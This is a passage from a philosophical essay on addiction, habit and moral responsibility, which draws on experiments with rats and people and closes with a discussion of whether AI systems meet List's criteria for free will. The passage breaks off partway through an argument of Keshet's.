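Holton and Berridge explain such relapses by separating *wanting* something from *liking* it. They argue that the two depend on different processes in the brain, and that addictive drugs can increase wanting without increasing liking. On their account, a strong desire for a drug need not reflect great pleasure, or even an expectation of pleasure, although we normally come to want the things we have enjoyed.

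Much of their evidence comes from rats. Researchers measure a rat's wanting by how hard it works for something, and its liking by facial reactions to taste that human infants share, such as sticking out the tongue. In one experiment, they destroyed 98 per cent of the dopamine neurons in two areas of rats' brains. The rats no longer wanted food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still liked it, and their faces showed normal enjoyment when pleasant food was put in their mouths.

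Cindy Wyvell produced the opposite effect. She trained rats to press a lever for sugar on some days, and on others taught them to associate a noise with free sugar. Then she injected a tiny amount of amphetamine, which increases dopamine, into the brains of some of the rats, and tested them all with no sugar present. In silence, the treated rats pressed the lever no more than the others. When they heard the noise, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50 per cent more than untreated rats who heard it. The drug had not made them enjoy sugar more than usual. The effect came and went with the noise, and Holton and Berridge think it very unlikely that the rats' expectations of pleasure did too.

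In a further experiment, rats that had received amphetamine and then gone ten days without it still pressed twice as often in response to the noise as rats that had never had the drug. This could explain why a street corner or a glass pipe can trigger a craving in someone who stopped using long ago.

To explain how a drug might do this, Holton and Berridge consider how an animal could adjust its desire for a food to the food's average value. It doesn't need to remember every sample. If it has tried the food *n* times, and the next sample has value *V*, it can use the rule

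new average = old average + (*V* − old average) / (*n* + 1).

For instance, if four strawberries had an average value of 6 and the fifth has a value of 11, the average rises by a fifth of the difference, to 7. Other theorists think dopamine carries a correction of this kind and that it changes what the animal *expects* to enjoy, whereas Holton and Berridge think it changes what the animal *wants*, without first changing a belief about enjoyment. An ordinary food causes a large correction only when it is unusually good. A drug that acts directly on dopamine can cause one with every dose, even if the dose gives little pleasure, and the desire becomes attached to whatever cues are present at the time.

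Because this desire doesn't rest on a belief that the drug is good, learning that the drug is bad does little to remove it. Holton and Berridge also think people don't usually weigh a craving against their other desires before acting on it. Unless something stops it, a craving leads fairly directly to action. William James reported an alcoholic who said he would walk through cannon fire to reach a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge reply that real addicts go round the cannonballs or wait for a lull, just as smokers wait until the plane has landed. They conclude that cravings are very hard, but not impossible, to resist.

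The experiments with rats support the first half of that conclusion better than the second, which depends on what people do. They also can't show how much human drug use comes from wanting of this kind. A man who drinks to sleep has a purpose, and he might also have a craving. Pickard's explanation and the one based on craving may both be true of him, perhaps at different times.

### Strong desires and stubborn ones

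Burdman doubts that the strength of individual cravings matters most. People with addictions rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale when researchers ask. And a tennis player may want to win her first big tournament more than she has ever wanted anything, and still have full control over what she does. Burdman thinks addictive desires are unusual because they are *recalcitrant*, meaning that what normally weakens a desire fails to weaken them.

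He contrasts them with the desires of Emilio, who loved hunting with his father as a boy. At college, Emilio gradually lost the inclination to hunt as he came to think that hunting for sport was wrong. Bad experiences can also weaken a desire, as when someone goes off a food that once made her ill. The three people in Buenos Aires still wanted the drug even though they had just had about the worst experience a drug can give, short of death.

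In *Reconciling the Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* (Blog of the APA), Quinn Gibson thinks recalcitrance is only part of the explanation. Like Holton and Berridge, Gibson holds that a cue can trigger a motive that often bypasses deliberation. These "hybrid intentions", as Gibson calls them, are like appetites in that they arise involuntarily and do not respond to the person's judgement, but like intentions they lead to action unless something inhibits them. The closer a hybrid intention comes to literal compulsion, the better the excuse it provides.

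Hart's bookseller shows that a cue doesn't always have this effect. He had a pipe beside him and had smoked fifteen minutes earlier, and according to Holton and Berridge a small dose of cocaine increases craving for more. Yet he compared the next dose with five dollars and chose the money. Burdman's account allows for this, because a stubborn desire does its damage by recurring and may be quite weak on any given occasion.

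### Control over one dose and control over a habit of years

Because cravings recur, someone could have excellent control over each dose and still be very unlikely to get through a month without using. Suppose a woman who is trying to quit has ten cravings a day and a 99 per cent chance of resisting each one. Over thirty days she would have 300 cravings, and her chance of resisting them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that cravings are independent of one another and equally hard to resist. Real cravings are not independent, and some are much harder to resist than others.

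Refusing a drug in return for a small payment is weak evidence of control over the whole pattern of use. If a cocaine user turns down a dose for five dollars, we might reasonably conclude that she could refuse that dose, but not that she could stop taking cocaine. Contingency management, which rewards abstinence with vouchers or prizes, is better evidence because it continues for weeks. It also suggests that in ordinary life she may lack a reason to abstain today that is as definite as today's craving. The benefits of quitting are much larger than a voucher, but a single dose seems to reduce them only slightly.

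The size of a reason is also a poor guide to whether someone will act on it. Burdman mentions people with severe alcoholism who, to stay sober, choose to take a medication that will make them violently ill if they drink. Many of them drink anyway, even though they know the penalty is certain. The evidence makes it hard to believe Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", which would mean that anyone who could pass up a weak dose for five dollars could also stay sober for the sake of her health or her children.

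These drinkers recognise the reason against drinking so clearly that they arranged to be punished for ignoring it. Their problem is reactivity, the ability to act on the reasons one sees. Addiction can also impair receptivity, the ability to recognise those reasons. Burdman quotes a phone call, tapped by police in Buenos Aires, in which one speaker asked for some of the tainted cocaine. On hearing that two people who tried it had ended up in hospital, the speaker said, "In my case, it's gonna be fine". The speaker had the information but did not treat it as a reason to refuse. Neil Levy has described a less obvious failure, in which a person's judgement about using shifts back and forth although she has learned nothing new, so that she sincerely thinks it isn't worth it in the morning but sincerely thinks it is by evening.

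A voucher might help the drinkers, who need something to strengthen a judgement they have already made. Someone whose judgement changes every evening may do better to hand over her bank card in the morning. This difference also complicates blame, because in the evening she does what she then believes is best, while the drinkers act against their own judgement.

### Degrees of control

Burdman's own theory concerns how much control people with addictions have, rather than whether they have any. A person's control over using a drug is the degree to which she would respond to possible sufficient reasons not to use it. Almost everyone with an addiction would respond to some such reasons and so has some control. But a person with an addiction would respond to fewer of them than she would if she were not addicted and her circumstances were otherwise similar. Impaired receptivity and impaired reactivity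 can both cause this reduction.

On this account, some causes of reduced control can lie outside the person. Burdman includes social conditions and immediate surroundings alongside cravings and distorted thinking. It is much harder to refuse a drug among friends who are using it, so a woman might gain control by moving to another town, without any change in her character. This fits the evidence from the laboratory and the clinic, and we already talk about control this way when we say that a driver has less control of her car on ice.

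The word "smaller" is less precise than it seems. If one woman would give up cocaine for her job or her son, and another only for her son, the first clearly has more control. But if the second woman would give it up only for money, neither set of reasons contains the other. Counting reasons won't help, since "her son asked her to stop" and "her son asked her twice" are hardly two separate reasons. We would have to decide which reasons matter more. This might be sensible when judging blame, because what matters then is whether she could respond to the reasons she actually ignored. As a general measure of control, Burdman's proposal probably gives only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of people can't be ranked.

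Burdman himself thinks the theory is hard to apply. In his example, Diego invites his new partner, Juan, to dinner with his parents, and Juan turns up heavily intoxicated. If Juan has a severe addiction, he is less to blame than an otherwise identical man without one, because it was harder for him to respond to what he owed Diego. But Diego needs to know how much harder it was that afternoon. He can't work this out from evidence that Juan sometimes controls his drug use or sometimes fails to, because a man with partial control would do both. A diagnosis is of limited help, because the manual classes an addiction as severe if the patient meets at least six of eleven criteria, and one of these, tolerance to the drug, is weak evidence of how much control he has. Blaming Juan too much would be unfair to him, but Diego may treat him as less than a full moral agent by blaming him too little.

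Diego has this problem only because turning up intoxicated was something Juan did. If Juan had fallen ill on the way to dinner, there would have been nothing to blame him for. Burdman holds that even severe addictive use is intentional, since people use drugs from motives, through decisions, and usually with a fair understanding of the consequences. In Buenos Aires, three people knew there was leftover cocaine at home, and they took it. The argument from insensitivity would suggest that nobody took it, because even a brush with death had failed to stop it happening. The three still acted, though they may well have had much less control over whether to take it than most people would, and a court or a friend might excuse them for that reason.

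## Habits and instructions in competent people

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there than people with weaker habits. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit did not affect how much they ate. Nobody would call these people addicts or doubt that the eating was their own action. But their eating in the cinema depended little on whether the popcorn was worth eating, and buying food for a dead cat is faulty in the same way.

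Psychologists who study *habit* define it by this kind of insensitivity. In everyday speech a habit is anything a person does regularly, but regular behaviour need not be insensitive. A commuter might catch the 8.15 every day for ten years because it is the fastest train, then change trains as soon as a new timetable makes another one faster. Psychologists test for habit in their sense with *outcome devaluation*, in which an experimenter makes a reward worthless and then checks whether the behaviour that used to earn it continues.

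### Rats and spoiled food

The Cambridge psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed a test that they reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food without having to work for it. The experimenters then put each rat off one of the two foods by making it ill after it ate that food. Back at the lever, rats that had gone off the food they used to work for pressed less than rats that had gone off the other one. Since all the rats had been ill, illness alone could not explain the difference.

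The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had delivered the spoiled food, a rat could have learned by trial and error that pressing no longer had a pleasant result. Without food, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. Psychologists call behaviour that passes the test *goal-directed*.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats could lose this sensitivity with practice. After moderate training they pressed less for a spoiled food, but after much longer training they kept pressing for it.

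Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. Rats form habits sooner when food becomes available only at intervals, however much they press a lever, than when pressing more earns more food. In the first case, a rat gets little evidence that its rewards depend on how much it presses. De Wit and colleagues also cite a study in which rats that could choose between two responses stayed goal-directed even after extensive training.

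### A stored value and a plan

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a theory of how the same animal could be sensitive to a reward's value at first and insensitive later. They suggested that the brain has two ways of choosing an action. One is to plan, using knowledge of what each action leads to and how much that result is worth now. The other is to store a single number for each action, which reflects how well the action has turned out in the past. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* explains that this second method keeps no record of what the action leads to. As a result, it needs little computation but is slow to adapt.

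Suppose a food is worth 1.0 to a rat, and after long training the stored value of pressing a lever for it is also 1.0. The experimenter then spoils the food in the rat's home cage, so that it is worth 0. A rat that plans would infer that pressing leads to worthless food, and would lower its value for pressing to 0 before touching the lever again. The stored value would still be 1.0 at the first test, because pressing has not yet led to anything bad. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* makes the general point that a system relying on stored values cannot revise its policy until it experiences the consequences of following it.

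If the lever now starts to deliver the spoiled food, the stored value changes by the rule

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each press reduces the stored value by a tenth, so after *n* presses it is 0.9ⁿ. The value is about 0.109 after 21 presses and about 0.098 after 22, so it takes 22 presses to fall below 0.1, while the planner needed none. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would take only four.

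In the real test, where no food arrives, the stored value of pressing would fall even in a rat that still liked the food. Experimenters therefore can't conclude much from a rat pressing less as the test goes on. They have to compare its pressing with that of rats whose food is still good, or with a second response that earns something the rat still wants.

A creature that relied only on stored values would not be running one of Mayr's closed programs, because it would have learned its habits from experience and could lose them the same way. It would respond to a change only after meeting it as a result of its own action, so a warning about the food would not affect its behaviour.

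Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain relies on whichever method currently gives the more certain answer. Planning makes good use of limited experience, but it can produce errors when there are several steps. A stored value is unreliable at first but improves with practice, so the brain eventually relies on it instead. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) describes a later theory, on which people plan when the gain in accuracy is worth the time and attention. On either theory, it makes sense to rely on habit as long as the value of the result stays the same.

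### Trying to produce habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that practice has the same effect on people as on rats. Their participants spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two snacks. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer liked it. The people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

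Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments to try to show that more practice makes people less sensitive to the value of a reward. The last two closely copied Tricomi's experiment, but without the scanner.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the experimenters removed the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
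| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Took away one earpiece |
| Pressing keys for symbolic coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Said that some coins now cost points |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | One day or three (on average about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) | Offered one snack until people wanted no more |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | One day or three (on average about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) | Offered a large bonus of one snack |

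None of the five experiments provided good evidence that longer training produced stronger habits. Most people adjusted well however long they had practised. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by an average of 74 per cent for the disconnected wrist and only 2 per cent for the other. In the noise experiment, the people with the most practice were, if anything, more sensitive than those with half as much.

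In the last experiment, people who had trained for three days were more inclined than those who had trained for one to say that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". But when they had to respond quickly for only the snack they preferred, they hardly ever pressed for the other one. Their overall automaticity scores were not reliably higher than those of the one-day group, so this is only tentative evidence that an action can feel automatic to someone who would still stop if it became pointless.

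De Wit and colleagues warn that more training might have produced habits. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254 days. A few thousand key presses over three days may not have the same effect as months of repeating an everyday action, such as locking the same door.

Larger studies have not replicated the original result. Pool, Gera and colleagues, in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (2022), repeated Tricomi's experiment at four laboratories with more than 300 people, and longer training made no significant difference in any of their five studies. Gera and colleagues, in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain* (2023), used a scanner with 123 people, 62 of whom trained for three days and 61 for one, and again found no clear effect of longer training. This suggests that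 the stress of lying in a scanner does not explain the original result.

Both research teams noticed that many participants in each group had not adjusted to the change in value. They proposed that one day of the task is enough to create habits, so more practice would have no further effect. In an exploratory analysis, Pool and colleagues also found that people low in stress and anxiety seemed to become more habitual with practice, whereas highly stressed people already seemed habitual after a single day.

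Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew that nobody would force them to eat their winnings immediately, so someone who was full of M&Ms might well have kept earning more for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that stood for money, and after training they told participants that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. This time 71 of 107 people adjusted strongly. Those who had trained for longer were more likely to do so, with 40 of 52 adjusting strongly after three days of training, compared with 31 of 55 after one.

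When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier sets of data, they found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also tended to change their pressing less. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so most of the variation between people must have some other source. Still, the finding is a good reason to be careful about calling the pressing "habitual", because someone who still wants the snack, even if only for later, has no reason to stop earning it.

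### Habits that appear when there is no time to think

Experiments have been more successful at producing habits when people have to hurry. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which key to press for each of four pictures, in either one session or four days of practice, and then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When they had to respond very quickly, people who had practised longer pressed the old key by mistake more often. When they had a little more time, this difference disappeared.

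Oh and Collins, in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (2025), found a similar pattern without forcing anyone to rush. Their participants learned which keys moved an orange figure through a maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a blue figure's rules, which reversed two of the old responses, with the two figures appearing in random order. On each test trial, people had three seconds to press as many keys as they liked. Between half a second and one second into the trial, people who had practised the older rules for longer had a stronger tendency to slip back into them. This difference had largely disappeared by the last half-second.

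The result comes from only 73 people, because Oh and Collins excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for inattention or for pressing keys indiscriminately. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a version in which a mild penalty for errors reduced exclusions from about half to about 30 per cent but made the effect of training slightly less reliable.

Practice seems to let people prepare a response very quickly, and they usually correct it when it is wrong and they have time. An overtrained rat that presses a lever for spoiled food is a poor model of someone who corrects herself within two seconds. There may be exceptions. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who used a phone app in their daily lives became less sensitive to the value of a reward with longer training, although those most engaged with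 the app were more likely to remain goal-directed.

The evidence for the theory of stored values is also weaker in people than in rats. Researchers can estimate how much a person relies on such values from the pattern of her choices in other tasks. If this reliance makes behaviour habitual, people who rely on stored values more should be less sensitive when a reward loses its value. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that found no such relation, and in the experiment with the phone app, people who relied on them more were, if anything, more goal-directed. The arithmetic shows how a simple learner could be insensitive in this way, but not that a person who eats stale popcorn is such a learner.

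### Instructions that outlast the payoffs

Unlike rats, people often acquire a routine by being told what to do. Steven Hayes and colleagues studied this in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction* (1986). Students pressed a button for rewards in two alternating kinds of period. In one, fast pressing earned the most rewards, and in the other, only a press that followed a pause earned one. The experimenters told some students to press fast, some to press slowly, and some to do each at the appropriate time. They gave the rest no advice about speed. Later, pressing the button no longer earned rewards.

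Some students had pressed at the right speeds without anyone telling them to, and their behaviour changed when the rewards stopped. Students who had pressed at those speeds on instruction tended to carry on. Both groups had collected the rewards and seemed to respond to them, but the instructed students had apparently been responding to what the experimenters told them.

Their persistence was not necessarily foolish. They might reasonably have thought that the experimenters knew more about the task than they did, or that a good participant does as she is told. Pressing a button also took little effort, and once the rewards had stopped, no other speed would have worked better. An earlier study by Mark Galizio, *Contingency-Shaped and Rule-Governed Behavior* (1979), shows that people did stop following inaccurate instructions when obeying cost them money.

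Whether an instruction is worth testing depends on what the test would cost and how likely the instruction is to be out of date. Suppose that trying a different speed for a minute would cost a student 10 cents if the instruction was still correct, but gain her $5 over the rest of the session if it wasn't. If *p* is the probability that the instruction is out of date, the test is worthwhile when 5*p* is greater than 0.10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 2 per cent. A student who trusts the experimenter almost completely can sensibly leave the instruction untested. After fifty presses without a reward, she should probably trust the instruction less, and if her confidence never changes, she is no longer relying on evidence.

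Some rules are useful only if people don't reconsider them each time. The philosopher Joseph Raz called the reasons behind such rules *exclusionary*, because they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose a woman decides never to lend money to her relatives because she knows she believes any sad story a cousin tells her. When a cousin tells her one, she refuses without weighing it. She is ignoring the story for a good reason, though she might look as rigid as the wasp going back into its burrow. She could also drop the rule if she found that she had become a better judge of stories.

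Her policy becomes harder to defend if she knows that this cousin's story is true, can easily afford the loan, and refuses only because it is her rule. J. J. C. Smart accused some moral philosophers of "rule worship" for recommending that people follow a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good. A defender of the rule can reply that people are often wrong when they claim to know such things. That is a good reason to be cautious about exceptions, but it depends on her judgement still being poor, which someone has to check from time to time.

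The instructed students are a very clear case of agency, because they understood a rule and applied it to the period they were in, as Kant's rational beings do. They were pressing their buttons even though their behaviour was insensitive, so insensitive behaviour can be an agent's doing.

### Blind habit and intelligent skill

Habits look less like Kant's model, because the person need not have any rule in mind. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle contrasted blind habits with intelligent skills. In a habitual practice "one performance is a replica of its predecessors", whereas in an intelligent one each performance benefits from those before it. Drill produces habits, as when recruits learn to shoulder their rifles in a fixed series of movements, while training produces skills such as marksmanship or map-reading. Ryle gives the example of a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high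 wind, who watches where he puts his feet, tries out doubtful holds and is ready for something to go wrong, all without reciting instructions to himself or planning each step in advance.

Ryle argued against the idea that intelligent action must follow a separate act of thinking, and his example of the mountaineer is a strong argument against it. His account of habit is weaker. A rat that relies on stored values acts from habit, but each press, rewarded or not, changes the value that controls the next one, so its later presses do in a sense benefit from earlier ones. To distinguish the mountaineer from the rat, Ryle has to rely on the mountaineer's care and readiness rather than his continued learning.

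People acting from habit also usually respond to some of what is happening around them. Oh and Collins mention a driver who turns left at a familiar junction, as she does on the way to work, although today she is going to the doctor and should turn right. Presumably she still drives skilfully, signalling, waiting for a gap in the traffic and steering round a cyclist. Ryle's contrast fits features of what she does better than it fits the whole, because her choice of direction is habitual in his sense but her steering isn't.

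Julia Annas uses a similar contrast to argue that virtue can be both automatic and intelligent. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she compares a generous person with an expert pianist, who no longer thinks about where to put her fingers but can adapt her playing and explain it to a pupil. This is a plausible account of people who practised because they wanted to improve, but many ordinary habits, good and bad, form without anyone aiming at them. A man who always folds his newspaper the same way may have nothing to teach a pupil about it.

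### The power to step in

Bill Pollard's account covers both the newspaper and the piano. In *Explaining Actions with Habits* (2006) and related papers, he argues that a habitual act can be a genuine action even though the person neither deliberates nor has a reason in mind. The act is automatic and comes from a history of doing the same thing, but she can stop it, which she can't do with a reflex such as the widening of her pupils. Pollard's idea resembles Frankfurt's example of the driver who lets his car coast downhill but is ready to take the wheel.

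The experiments with time pressure bear on this power. People who have two or three seconds usually correct a well-practised response, so they evidently can step in. When Hardwick's participants had to respond in a fraction of a second, they often pressed the old key before they could stop themselves. If an action requires the power to stop it at the time, some of those key presses were not actions, although a press a second later would have been. That seems too sharp a distinction between two movements of the same finger in the same task. Pollard could say that the participants were able to refuse to answer so quickly, but this would make them agents in taking part, not in pressing the wrong key.

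The power can also be hard to use over a longer period. People can try to change a habit by forming a plan in advance, such as "if I see the signal, I will press the other key". *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes work in which such plans disrupted an association people had learned over five days in a laboratory, but did not break their unwanted smoking habits.

A deeper objection is that an unused power to intervene cannot explain what makes a habitual act an action. Suppose a man walks home by his usual route, thinking about dinner. A scientist has secretly fitted a device that would block any attempt to stop or turn off, but he never tries, so the device does nothing. He can't intervene, yet his walk seems as much an action as it was yesterday. The example works like Frankfurt's story of Jones, and it suggests that we should look for something that actually happens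 during the walk.

One reply, like Vihvelin and Smith's about Jones, is that he keeps his general ability to stop. But it is still unclear why an unused ability should matter. A better reply is that being ready to step in involves actually doing something. Frankfurt's coasting driver differs from a driver asleep in an identical car because he is watching the road, even if both reach the bottom of the hill without touching the wheel. The coasting driver's watching is something he does, even though it has no effect on this journey. The man with the device in his head is also watching where he is going, which would explain why he still seems to be walking home.

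If this is right, Pollard's account should put more weight on monitoring and less on the mere power to intervene. The two usually go together, but a passenger can watch the road closely without being able to steer. Monitoring is therefore not enough, and the movement a person monitors must also come from him. Monitoring also comes in degrees. Most people have arrived somewhere with no memory of the last mile, but they may still have been watching the road to some degree, because people can attend to something and then forget it.

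### Blame for a habit

Suppose a nurse has taken a drug from the same drawer for six years. On Monday the hospital tells her that the drawer now holds a stronger version. On Thursday, while answering a colleague's question, she reaches in as usual and gives a patient too much. She knew about the change, she wanted to give the right dose, and nothing compelled her. She is to blame only if she could fairly have been expected to do better at some point.

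According to *tracing* theories, a person can be responsible for an act she could not control at the time if it results from something she controlled earlier. The usual example is a drunk driver. By the time he hits someone, he may be unable to respond to reasons, but he could respond to them when he decided to drink. Fischer and Ravizza accept tracing in such cases. Aristotle had applied a similar idea to character, arguing that people who have become unjust are responsible for being so because they were once free not to become unjust.

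Tracing responsibility back to the formation of a habit works badly. The nurse's habit was harmless for six years and probably made her better at her job, so she did nothing wrong in forming it. Manuel Vargas raised a more general problem in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). In one of his examples, Jeff deliberately makes himself into a jerk at fifteen because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. Many years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees with a casual cruelty that now comes naturally to him. He seems responsible for how he treats them, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen it.

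Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff only had to be able to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, not that he would do so on this particular afternoon. They also doubt that tracing is necessary here, since Jeff may still be able to see that he is hurting people and stop. Both points are reasonable, though the first requires a good deal of foresight from a fifteen-year-old, and neither is a reason to trace the nurse's mistake back to her first week in the job.

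Alternatively, we can ask whether she was monitoring what she did on Thursday. She could have read the label, and reading labels is part of her job. But if she was distracted, she did not decide to skip reading it, and nobody can monitor everything. A habit is useful because it lets a person attend to something else. Whether we can fairly expect her to have checked depends on how dangerous a mistake would be, which is why we expect more care with a syringe than with a bag of popcorn.

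A third moment came between the start of the habit and the mistake, on Monday, when the nurse learned that her routine had become dangerous. She had time to think, and anyone who has worked on a ward knows that people reach for the usual drawer out of habit. She could have taped it shut or asked a colleague to check her for a week. If she did nothing, the best case for blaming her is that she failed to act on Monday, when she knew the reason to act and no habit was in the way. If she taped the drawer and somebody removed the tape, she has a much better excuse, even though she gave the same dose.

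## Which machines the criteria count as agents

Suppose the hospital had used a dispensing cabinet instead of a nurse. The cabinet opens drawer 14 whenever a doctor prescribes a certain drug, and it keeps opening that drawer after someone refills it with a stronger version. Nobody would say that the cabinet should have been more careful on Monday. But suppose a language model, a program that generates text, runs the cabinet and has access to the ward's email. It can find the notice about the stronger drug, work out a new dose and ask the pharmacist to confirm it. It is much less obvious whether this machine does these things in the sense that the nurse would, and whether anyone could fairly blame it for a mistake.

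### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we should judge machines by the standard we already use for people. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* It acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* There are different courses of action that it could take.
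- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

Under these criteria, a system needn't be conscious or unpredictable to count as an agent. List never orders alcohol in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he still chooses his drink.

List judges whether a machine meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, except that List treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability. His standard seems to have softened since a draft (List 2024) in which he asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent.

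To be an intentional agent, a machine needs states that represent how things are and states that represent how they should be. Critics say language models have neither, because they only produce text that statistically fits the text they receive. List answers that an accurate picture of the world may help predict text, so a model could acquire one as a by-product of training. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that track where places are and when events happened. This is some evidence of representation, but a printed map also represents where places are. The information counts as a belief only if it helps determine what the system does.

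List's test for alternative possibilities starts from how we explain choices. When political scientists explain why someone voted for one party, they assume she could have voted for another. If we explain a machine's behaviour in the same way, we also assume it could have acted otherwise.

Many computer programs are deterministic, but List argues that they can still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a travel program's memory could be in either of two detailed states, *a* and *b*. In both, the program counts as wanting a cheap flight and believing that two airlines offer one at the same price. It will book with the first airline from *a* and with the second from *b*. Its wants and beliefs are therefore compatible with either booking, even though its detailed state determines which one it makes. List thinks the alternatives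 that free will requires are those at the level of wants and beliefs.

The same reasoning applies to dice. The description "a die in a shaken cup" leaves six results open, although the die's exact motion may allow only one. List can correctly say that we have no reason to explain a die as an agent, but then openness at the higher level doesn't distinguish a choice from a throw. If the travel program has the same wants and beliefs in *a* and *b*, those wants and beliefs cannot explain why it picked one airline over the other. Ayer worried that uncaused choices would be a matter of chance, and that worry seems to return at the higher level.

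Causal control requires a mental state to be a *difference-making* cause of an action. In List's example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes the difference to his raising his arm if he would not raise it without the intention, and would still raise it with the intention in other, similar circumstances. A particular pattern of firing neurons usually doesn't meet the first condition, because a slightly different pattern would have raised the arm too. For a machine, we ask whether its goals and representations ever explain its actions better than the details of its algorithm do.

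### Thermostats, chess computers and compulsive hand-washers

List denies that a thermostat has free will, because we can explain it at least as well, and more simply, as a mechanical device. He says the same of a chess computer that considers every legal move and makes the one that scores highest on some measure. We could describe the computer as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns each position a next one. This description mentions no choices, and List thinks it explains the computer's behaviour equally well.

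List is convincing about the thermostat, but chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so nobody could write out a chess computer's rule position by position. In practice, we would say that the next position is the one that scores highest, and List acknowledges in a footnote that this may not really have eliminated choice. Someone playing against the computer has to consider what it is trying to do, which is why chess computers were one of Dennett's favourite examples of the intentional stance. List also says that we could ascribe choice to an AI system so complex that other explanations were not practically feasible, and a strong chess program seems to meet that standard.

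Complexity alone can't be enough for agency. The weather is extremely complex, but we gain nothing by ascribing beliefs to it. We would also gain nothing by ascribing them to a musical clock with a million moving parts that played the same long tune whatever happened around it. But a complex system in which only the goals were fixed would pass List's test.

Suppose a program buys milk for a school canteen. It compares suppliers, prepares for strikes and negotiates by email, and nobody can make sense of its messages without considering its goal and its information. When the school closes for good, the program processes the announcement, infers that the usual gate will be locked, and tells the driver to use another. Its goal explains its behaviour better than anything else does. It has options, and its goals and beliefs make the difference to which one it takes, so it has free will on List's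 account, even though nothing it could learn would stop it buying milk.

List could accept this result, since he thinks free will comes in degrees and is not enough for moral responsibility. But a person who fears she isn't free may fear being like the milk program, which is resourceful about everything except whether to continue.

List also intends his conditions to exclude people who act from compulsion. Yet the hand-washer's urge passes both of his tests for a difference-making cause. Without the urge she wouldn't wash her hands, and with it, in similar circumstances, she would. A more severe compulsion passes the second test even more easily, because fewer circumstances could stop her from acting on it. Her judgement that she shouldn't wash makes no difference to what she does, so List could require that a person's judgement control her action. But then he would also have to exclude someone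 who takes a second slice of cake against her better judgement, and few people would call that compulsion.

Perhaps the hand-washer fails a different condition because she has no alternative to washing. We would then need to explain how she differs from Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, and rejected it because taking it would have meant abandoning his values. The natural explanation is that Luther would have recanted if he had come to see good reason to, whereas the hand-washer sees good reason to stop and carries on. But that explanation relies on responsiveness to reasons, which is not one of List's three conditions. Without it, the conditions seem to describe a fairly rich kind of agency that compulsive people share.

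### Planning agents and random draws

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, uses the same three conditions to argue that some AI systems already have "functional" free will. List would drop the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. Martela's claim is about language models combined with memory, planning and some means of acting. Such a system can set itself goals, turn them into plans and adjust its tactics as it gets feedback.

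According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela examined Voyager, a real system that plays Minecraft, and some fictional killer drones. Since nobody has observed one of these drones, they can show only what the criteria imply. Voyager uses a language model to propose its next task and write code to carry it out, and it saves working programs to use again. Its behaviour is much easier to predict from what it is trying to build than from the numbers inside the model.

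We may need to assume that Voyager has goals and options to predict what it will do, but calling it free doesn't improve any prediction. Martela therefore goes too far when he says, as quoted in The Debrief, that to understand such agents and predict their behaviour we "need to assume they have free will". Like the milk program, Voyager makes many choices but doesn't choose its overall aim, because its designers fixed that aim as discovering as much of the game as it can.

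Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. To make commitments, an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning thoughts that are about something for the thinker herself, and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
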